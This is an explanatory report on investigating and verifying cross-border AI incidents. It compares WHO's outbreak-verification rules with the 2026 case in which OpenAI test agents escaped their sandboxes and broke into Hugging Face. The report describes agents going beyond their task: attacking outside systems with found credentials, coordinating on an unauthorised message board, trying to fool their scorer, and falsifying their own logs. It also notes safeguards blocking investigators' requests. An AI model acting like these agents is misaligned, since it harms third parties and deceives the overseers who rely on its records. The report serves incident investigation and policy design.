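# How an international body could investigate and verify reported AI incidents

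## What has to be established, and who can demand answers today

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system causes serious harm or unauthorised action, or nearly does. Some incidents stay within the company where they began, but others cross borders. For example, a developer in one country may train a system that a customer in a second country uses, causing damage in a third. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear sites, and the World Health Organization (WHO) can ask a government about a suspected outbreak, but no international body has such powers over AI.

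Calls for an international body to investigate AI incidents grew louder in the autumn of 2026. By then OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

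### Five questions about a bank

In November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, was asked there whether a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She said yes, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

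Before anyone pays, someone has to find out what happened. In this example, Barbados is the affected state, meaning the harm occurred in its territory or systems, and the United States is the home state, meaning it has legal authority over the developer. An investigation has to answer five questions, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Question | What would answer it | Who holds the evidence |
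|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Transfer records, alerts, copies of the bank's servers | The bank |
| Which system did it? | Network addresses and access keys from the break-in, matched against usage records | The bank, the developer, cloud providers |
| What caused it? | The agent's instructions and log, and the model's weights and settings on that day | The developer and the customer who ran the agent |
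| Is it over? | Signs that the agent is still running, or has left stolen passwords or copies of itself elsewhere | The developer, cloud providers, other victims |
| Who was responsible? | Contracts, earlier safety tests, internal warnings, the applicable law | The developer, the customer, the courts |

Barbados has neither the logs (time-stamped records of what the system received, produced and did) nor the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves). Its bank can answer the first question on its own and help answer the second. The rest of the inquiry depends on records held by others.

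The fourth question in the table, "Is it over?", is the most urgent. Somebody has to act on it before anyone understands the cause. The bank can close its own network while the agent keeps working against another bank, and perhaps only the developer or a cloud provider can see that.

Cause and responsibility are also more likely to lie with different parties than in an ordinary burglary. Suppose the log shows that a customer asked the agent to reconcile some accounts, and that the agent met a locked system and used a password it had found. The cause then lies in the model's behaviour. If the customer told the agent to steal, the agent was the customer's tool. If somebody stripped the safeguards from an open model (a technique engineers call abliteration) and passed it on, responsibility may fall on three parties at once. The bank's own records could look identical in all three cases.

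### Verification, investigation, attribution and evaluation

Verification, investigation and attribution are different tasks, though people often use the words interchangeably. Verification is checking whether a reported or rumoured event happened as described. In the bank example, that means checking whether money left the bank on the stated date without authorisation. Investigation is establishing how and why a verified event happened, including why the agent used the password. Attribution is identifying the system, developer, operator or state behind the event.

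An inquiry can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The bank might verify the theft in an afternoon, but attribution could take months, and the investigation might never be finished if the customer had deleted the log.

Pre-release evaluation differs from incident investigation because it happens before there is any event to explain. If the model broke into a mock bank in three out of ten attempts, that result would show what it could do under test conditions, but not who broke into the real bank. Even if every test attempt failed, the model could still be responsible, since the customer may have given it tools and permissions that the testers never tried. In the diplomacy of 2026, governments and companies promised far more about evaluation than about finding out what happened after an incident.

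### Who reports first, and what they might leave out

The developer usually has the best information about an incident. It can search its own logs for traffic to the bank, perhaps within hours. But it has a great deal to lose from lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, so it is tempted to report only the intrusion that outsiders have already noticed and to blame a configuration error. Developers can also have reasons to exaggerate, since an alarming account of what a model can do helps advertise it.

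Victims can see the damage but little of the AI system involved. A bank would rather not tell depositors about a theft, so it may absorb the loss quietly. Once the theft is public, the bank has an incentive to say that an AI attack was unstoppable, because it would look less at fault than if it admitted leaving a server unpatched.

Governments' motives are harder to judge because a government may have several roles in an incident. An affected state might exaggerate an incident to embarrass a rival, or conceal it because the vulnerability was in a ministry's own network. A home state may want to protect companies that its economy and armed forces depend on. A government that ordered an attack can now claim that the agent acted on its own. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries about the reverse case, in which an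 agent really does stray into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The same logs would be relevant evidence in both cases.

An employee may have read internal messages that no outsider will see, but often knows only one team's part of the company. Employees may stay quiet because they fear dismissal or own shares in the firm, or they may make a large claim from slight evidence because of a grievance or a strong conviction about AI risk. Journalists can publish what all the others would prefer to withhold, but they can rarely examine a log, and a dozen articles may rely on the same unnamed source. All of these reports can still be useful, but investigators need to check a first report against records that the person making it does not control.

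### Treaties bind states, and companies hold the evidence

Suppose Barbados asks the lab for the agent's log and the lab refuses. Barbadian courts can rule against the lab and enforce the ruling against any offices or assets it has on the island, but the log is stored on servers abroad, under another state's law. An international body would have even less power, because it would have no police or courts of its own and a treaty ordinarily binds only the states that accept it.

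So an inspector can read that log only if the company's home state has joined the treaty and given a domestic authority the legal power to compel the company. The state must then use that power when the request arrives, even though the answer may embarrass one of its most valuable firms.

Access also depends on the consent of very few states. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said models may come from a couple of places while the risk "can travel anywhere". If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty, its inspectors would have no access to the companies that matter most, even if well over a hundred other states ratified it.

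Two leaders have suggested ways for other countries to press the companies directly. Mottley wants every buyer to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and she said this "has to be a condition of the sale". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to agree to safety principles before they can enter markets. Both remarks are in allAfrica's account of the summit. Conditions like these could in principle also require companies to hand over logs after an incident, though neither leader proposed that. A large market could probably enforce such a requirement, though Barbados probably could not do so alone.

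Even if they had the log, many affected states would struggle to interpret it. Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

### What governments and companies agreed in the autumn of 2026

Three public calls and one bilateral arrangement appeared in the ten weeks starting in mid-September. None gives anyone the power to question a company, enter its premises or take its records after an incident.

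*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) comes closest to proposing a body that might one day have such a power. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It also asks governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", and UN member states to explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

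"Verification" here seems to mean checking that parties keep to agreed rules, as it normally does in arms control, because the word comes straight after standards. Checking whether an agent robbed a bank is a different task that requires different evidence. "Enabling" verification is also weaker than carrying it out, since an institution could enable it by publishing methods for national agencies to use, and the whole clause is only about what to "explore". Hindustan Times (2026) similarly notes that the text founds no agency, sets no thresholds and creates no mandatory testing regime.

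Twenty-two leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed at the launch. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

The Paris commitments of 9 November go further on incidents, and companies signed them, which they normally don't do with treaties. The Élysée published the commitments as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published the same declaration, with a list of signatories, on Government.nl as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent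 evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers who raise concerns about "systemic risks", which might not include a problem at a single bank.

The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on a common classification of incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. This information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. On a standing arrangement, the signatories commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". These provisions cover alerts, but recipients would have no right under them to demand the underlying logs, so the company would still decide what an alert contains.

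The reported number of signatories varies by date. The Dutch list has nine governments, including Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the next day Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, listed the United States, China, Google and Meta as non-signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the wording but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the declaration will not work without regulators and people to follow up. That seems right for incident reports,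 because the value of an alert that nobody can check depends entirely on the sender's candour.

At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The framework he proposed would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted states to develop it within a year and said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which Xinhua describes as an appeal for investment in AI capacity in the Global South.

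Guterres's list does not include investigation. "Independent oversight" could grow to include it, or could mean only that outside experts read what companies choose to publish. Three days earlier, Gill had said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and presented the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda.

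### The American and Chinese positions

The United States objects in principle to international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejects international bodies' efforts to assert central control over AI, and he contrasted national sovereignty with bureaucratic management. The objection also has a practical side, because many of the leading developers are American. An international inspectorate would spend much of its time inside American companies, and some of its staff would come from countries that compete with them. At home, the administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

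That position still allows for discussion. Bessent joined the Paris discussion, and Washington planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Before the November meeting with China, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. But the United States has not accepted a body that could require answers from it or its companies.

China speaks more warmly of international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing has long said that the UN should be the main forum for AI governance. At Shenzhen in November 2026 President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But supporting a UN forum commits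 a state to much less than consenting to an inspection does. China did not sign the Paris declaration and was not among the signatories of the Call for Control at its launch, and Xi did not offer outsiders access to any Chinese developer in his reported remarks.

The two governments have one arrangement of their own. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House described the outcome in similar terms, but wrote "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and said both leaders had adopted the phrase. Such a channel lets one side ask the other a question. Neither government has announced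 a duty to answer, a deadline or a right to see records, and a third country such as Barbados is not part of the channel.

The Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November was supposed to bring progress on the details. Beforehand, the investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" (he suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as candidates) and who sits at each end. The leaders' reported remarks answered neither question. Trump spoke of widening cooperation on AI, and he and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report. Washington had again tightened its controls on advanced AI chips three days before they met, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the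 disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when they parted.

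## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

The bank in Barbados is an invented example, but a real incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers all published accounts, so readers can trace who found out what, from which records, and with whose permission.

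### Nine days from the attack to its source

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should have had no open route to the internet. The agents found a way out, and from 11 to 13 July they moved through parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

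Hugging Face confirmed the break-in without help from OpenAI. Its monitoring software flagged the intrusion, and its staff used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials by "an autonomous AI agent system". The company had reported the incident to law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought it might have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model that had none.

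At first, OpenAI also did not know that its models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether any of its own data had leaked. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, but nobody initially connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

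The attribution therefore came from comparing two sets of records. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the activity to OpenAI through the server name, but its own logs could not have shown which of OpenAI's models had been running, or under what instructions.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of a software service that the agents shared. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused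 on these warnings, which Hugging Face had no way to discover itself. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms. The investigators planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

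The agreement listed seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question, set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and kept the right to remove any non-public information from the report.

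The team received about 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript is a log of one agent's run, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request further data. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the attack, so the team could not question it or run it again under the recorded conditions.

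The team tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, when it had about 285 transcripts, it could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search, which partly overlapped with the first set. With these, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and it estimated that its transcripts now covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

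This check seems worth copying because it lets an investigator measure what a company has left out without searching the company's servers. It requires two records of the same events, so an inspector who had received only the transcripts could not have used it.

The extra visits also changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own logs, and it would have published without knowing this if it had left after two days as planned.

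### What the agents did together, and why

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that one coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. The team found one agent that declined to take part and none that tried to alert a person.

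The published accounts differ about the motive. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage in which Hugging Face drew the same conclusion from its own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate correct answers. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not actually set up the scorer to make that check.

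The numbers behind this conclusion are less reliable than they look. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so most apparently had both aims. About 60 seemed to be driven mainly by the first and about 30 mainly by the second. An AI model classified the agents, and the team had no time to check its work closely. A better argument for the team's conclusion is that the agents already had the answers. The motive matters for prevention because a developer that thought the agents wanted to steal solutions might simply guard its solutions better, and these agents would still have had a reason to attack.

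OpenAI also corrected its first description of the more capable of the two models. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", which suggests a coming product. A week later it said the model was an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release. Small discrepancies remain between the two reports of 26 August. Both describe an agent finding working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, but the outside team counts two and OpenAI counts 14. The outside team could not compare the figures because it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, although OpenAI had reviewed several drafts of the team's report.

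### Logs that the agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agents falsified entries so that the log shows a command or result other than the real one. Every case the team found was a small test and easy to spot. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, and the team saw only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. The agents did not alter their chain of thought, which sometimes described the falsification.

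That is only partly reassuring, since careful falsification would be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in rewriting older entries during the period they studied. But the agents gained wider control of OpenAI's systems the following week, and OpenAI copied the message board afterwards, on 20 July. The team thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out.

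Some evidence disappeared for more ordinary reasons. The agents' computing environments sometimes crashed and restarted, which wiped an estimated 3 to 4% of their activity from the transcripts. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, the new version started without the messages agents had left on the old one. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but the outside team saw only one transcript from before the switch.

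### What the outside team could not check

The agreement did not cover the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, the adequacy of its remedies or how the behaviour had arisen in training. METR had called for inquiries that go this far. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI's report offers a partial explanation. It says the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that some of this training took place while an unauthorised message board was within reach. This may well be right, but the outside team had no mandate to test it.

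The team also had far too much material to read, so it handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and once failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The team could not rule out that its analysis agents had misled it.

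Hugging Face first tried to do its analysis with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used an unrelated open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The outside team had the same problem at OpenAI until the company lifted the filters. Before an incident happened, an international body would need a capable model of its own or a standing exemption from each company.

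At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that the team had identified. The team suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know what it was.

The investigators write that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes it. I see no reason in the published text to doubt them, but an inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to consider how the report might affect future invitations.

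### Which answers depended on OpenAI

| Question | What Hugging Face could establish | What OpenAI's cooperation added | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Yes, from its own logs | Other accounts and services that the agents had used | Transcripts confirm the attack, but the extent of the damage was out of scope |
| Which system did it? | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | Two OpenAI models | Wijk and colleagues agree, and attribute about 95% of the agents to the research model |
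| What caused it? | A probable aim, inferred from the agents' actions | Instructions, transcripts and chains of thought | Yes for behaviour from 7 to 13 July, no for training |
| Is it over? | The agents had lost access to its own systems | Shutdown of the tests and the models | Out of scope |
| Who was responsible? | A report to law enforcement | Missed warnings and staff decisions | Out of scope |

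Only the first question had a full answer before OpenAI came forward. The fourth shows most clearly how little a victim can see. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but on 19 July agents were still extending their control inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later said that all known work involving that family of research models had stopped by 23 July, but that it then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. The developer itself needed nine days to find that last version, and an outsider without access could not have found it.

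Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so American police and courts could in principle have compelled OpenAI to hand over records. Victims in other countries have fewer legal means of obtaining such records.

### Australia, UNCTAD and Anthropic

OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates don't show whether OpenAI was slow to discover the access or slow to report it. To settle that, investigators would need to know when OpenAI's staff first connected the access with their agents, and the evidence for that is in the company's internal records. OpenAI was already looking for such cases by 28 July, six weeks before the Australian government heard about the Medicare access. In an update that day, OpenAI wrote that it was finding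 a small number of other services where its models had used exposed credentials, and that it would keep notifying the owners.

The METR and Redwood inquiry did not cover this access, because the period OpenAI set for it began eight days later and targets unconnected with the Hugging Face attack were out of scope. Australia can examine the portal's own logs if they still exist. Many organisations delete routine logs after a few weeks or months, so a victim that is warned late may have lost its own evidence as well as time.

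UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN's trade agency in Geneva, also learned from OpenAI that it had been a target. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that a model had targeted the agency's statistics site more than 16,000 times between April and June. The agency disclosed this in late September and said that the activity had neither compromised confidential information nor disrupted the service. UNCTAD can check both statements against its own servers, but the link to an OpenAI model comes from OpenAI. Almost all of the activity occurred before the period the outside team examined.

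The figure of 16,000 is weak evidence of how serious the case was. Hugging Face recorded a similar number of actions in an incident where the agents took over live systems and copied private data. On a public statistics site, 16,000 contacts could be anything from clumsy downloading to repeated attempts to break in, and an investigator would have to see the requests to tell which.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations. The first public account again came from the developer. Each victim could look for traces in its own systems once it knew of the breach, but only Anthropic's records could show whether other organisations had been breached.

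UNCTAD has responded by calling for mandatory reporting. A duty to report might have shortened Australia's wait, if OpenAI knew of the access well before September. It would help less with events that a company sees but does not recognise as incidents. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI's staff saw the alert and knew which test it came from, but let the test continue.

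## Screening reports and asking for an explanation

Since 2007, the World Health Organization (WHO) has had the right to ask a government whether a rumoured outbreak is real and to expect a first reply within 24 hours, though it cannot enter the country without permission. This arrangement is the nearest precedent for the opening steps of an AI investigation, in which a body sorts through many reports and puts formal questions to the few parties that can answer them. WHO's powers come from the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

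### From a rumour to a formal request

Most of the information WHO's analysts screen does not reveal a new public health risk or event. According to WHO/Europe's *2025* (2025), the office analysed more than 110,000 pieces of information in the second half of 2025 and identified 35 new public health risks and 56 new events, or about one finding for every 1,200 items.

Under Article 6 of the Regulations, a state must notify WHO, on its own initiative, within 24 hours of assessing an event that may become an international emergency. Officials decide whether an event qualifies by using four questions in an annex. They ask whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it has a significant risk of spreading across borders, and whether other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. States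 must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

Under Article 9, whose current text is in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO may use unconfirmed reports from any source, such as a newspaper, a doctor or another government. It must assess them by established epidemiological principles, then tell the state concerned and try to obtain confirmation before acting on them. WHO may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". If an AI body adopted that rule unchanged, few employees of AI companies would risk talking to it.

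Under Article 10, WHO tells the government which reports it wants to verify. The government then has 24 hours to reply or acknowledge the request and to send whatever information it has on the status of the event. It must also give WHO fuller details, such as laboratory results and case numbers, but the article sets no deadline for those.

The treaty defines verification as a state giving WHO information "confirming the status of an event" on its territory, so the government does the verifying. An AI body that copied this definition would have no duty to check a government's answer against anyone else's records.

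WHO must also offer to help the state assess the event, and can offer to send international experts to the site. If the state declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, while taking the government's views into account. This is the strongest response that Article 10 provides, and it can harm the state because other countries may restrict travel or trade.

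Article 11 gives governments a modest reason to report events before others do. When a state notifies WHO of an event, WHO generally may not share the information with other states until, for example, it has confirmed international spread or declared an emergency. That restriction does not cover reports from unofficial sources, so a government that stays silent has less control over what its neighbours learn.

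### The amendments of 2025 and the states outside them

WHO's member states adopted amendments to the treaty on 1 June 2024, which took effect on 19 September 2025. The main change for outbreak verification is in Article 10, under which WHO "may" share information when a state declines its offer of help. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows "may" replaced with "should". WHO is now expected to share the information, though "should" is weaker than "shall", which the treaty uses for firm duties. A similar change to Article 8 means that a state that lacks the information to assess an event "should", rather than "may", keep WHO advised. Each state must also have a national authority to coordinate its work under the treaty. Before the amendments, it needed only a focal point, the office that answers WHO at any hour.

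The 24-hour deadline and the rules on unofficial reports did not change. There is still no deadline after which an unanswered offer of help counts as declined, so a government can stall without formally refusing. The United States had proposed a 48-hour deadline in 2022, but the final text does not include it.

In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO had set up at its members' request, had proposed much larger changes. It recommended that WHO be able to investigate dangerous pathogens in any country, with short-notice access to relevant sites, samples to test, and standing multiple-entry visas for its experts. It also wanted WHO to publish outbreak information at once, without a government's prior approval. States accepted neither idea in the amendments. Under Articles 10 and 13, experts still go to a site only if the state asks for them or accepts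 an offer, and under Article 11 WHO must still consult the state before it passes information on. Governments did not accept short-notice access even after a pandemic had killed millions of people, so it would be unwise to design an AI body on the assumption that they will accept it after one bad incident.

Eleven states rejected the amendments and two entered reservations, according to *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The United States, Israel and Italy were among those that announced a rejection. The older text still applies to states that rejected the amendments. WHO's overview page counts 182 of the 196 parties under the new text, but that figure predates September 2026, when the amendments were due to take effect for a few more. Those states had longer to decide because they had rejected an earlier set of changes.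 WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) names them as Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia.

The US position is less clear. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), HHS announced on 22 January that the United States had left WHO altogether. Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that it has not legally done so. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it met its financial obligations for the current fiscal year. It owed at least $133 million when the notice period ended. The Washington Post opinion piece *The U.S. remains in the WHO. That's a good thing* reports that WHO's assembly later refused even to acknowledge receiving the withdrawal letter.

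If that argument is right, the United States presumably remains bound by the older version of the Regulations, including the duty to reply within 24 hours; otherwise, that duty may have lapsed. Either way, WHO can still send a request, but whether the United States answers depends mostly on goodwill. American officials plan to get outbreak data through agreements with individual countries instead. Lawrence Gostin, a scholar of health treaties, doubts that they will sign more than a couple of dozen such agreements, according to Fortune (2026).

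Argentina has also tried to leave the WHO. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn’t Exist* describes a cluster of hantavirus cases in early 2026 on a cruise ship that had sailed from an Argentinian port, which is the kind of event that triggers duties to notify. An AI body would have this problem from the start, because the state it would most often need to question rejects the authority of such bodies in principle.

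### Requests to China and Tanzania

On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. In a defence of its conduct, WHO (2026) states that it asked China for more information immediately after the first reports. WHO's chronology dates the request to 1 January 2020 and China's reply to 3 January, so the reply took roughly twice as long as Article 10 allows.

The gaps in China's reply probably mattered more than its being a day late. China reported 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause, 11 of them severely ill. WHO passed this on to other states on 5 January, along with the Chinese investigators' view that there was no significant evidence of spread between people. Laboratories in China had by then sequenced a new coronavirus from patients' samples, but no genome became public until 11 January. WHO could not have learned from the reply that those sequences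 existed. An incomplete answer is harder to detect than a late one, because it can pass as adequate unless the recipient has an independent way to check it. WHO's later mission to study the origins of the virus ran into the same difficulty.

Tanzania gave WHO a much less detailed answer in September 2019, during a large Ebola epidemic in the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo. WHO heard unofficially that a patient in Dar es Salaam had died of suspected Ebola, and later that a test was positive. On 14 September the government told WHO that there was no Ebola in the country. It did not supply clinical details or test results, despite several requests, and it did not send samples to an outside laboratory for a second test. WHO made all this public on 21 September. Tanzania summoned WHO's representative to explain the statement, but still did not provide the missing information. No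 outbreak became apparent afterwards, so the denial may well have been true, but WHO had no way to confirm it.

Tanzania's second denial was more specific and lasted less than a week. On 10 January 2025, WHO received reports from inside the country of suspected Marburg disease, a relative of Ebola, in the north-western region of Kagera. On 14 January, it publicly reported nine suspected cases, including eight deaths. The health minister replied that laboratory tests had been negative. On 20 January, President Samia Suluhu Hassan announced a confirmed case, with WHO's director-general beside her. When the outbreak ended in March, officials had counted two confirmed and eight probable cases, and all ten patients had died.

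Publication may not have caused the reversal, since it had no visible effect in 2019. The 2025 case also differed in that Tanzania had a different president, WHO's director-general travelled there, and the ongoing outbreak kept producing new samples to test. The first samples might also have been truly negative, in which case the minister's answer was honest but out of date within days. WHO went public in both cases under the old wording of Article 10, so changing "may" to "should" would have made little difference to either.

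### How often governments reply on time

WHO sent governments 255 verification requests in 2025 and received a response to 61% of them within 24 hours, according to Ramakrishnan, who cites WHO's annual account of the Regulations. About 100 requests got no response in that time, and the account does not include how many of those governments answered later or why they were late. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, asked for this information in a statement to WHO's assembly in 2026.

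Even the 61% figure is generous, because a bare acknowledgement can count as a reply, and Tanzania's statement of September 2019 would count too. An AI body should therefore publish one figure for replies that arrived on time and another for replies that answered the questions. It should break both down by state and company, because a government has little reason to worry about an average that doesn't name it.

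Some delays come from outdated contact details rather than secrecy. A body cannot get an answer in 24 hours if its message goes to someone who has changed jobs. In 2023, only half of the national focal points updated their contact details, according to WHO's report for that year, which also noted continuing delays in notification and verification.

WHO also assessed 472 events in 2025 and substantiated 396 of them (84%), so events that reach this stage usually turn out to be real. The figure excludes any real events that analysts discarded earlier, when screening news articles and rumours.

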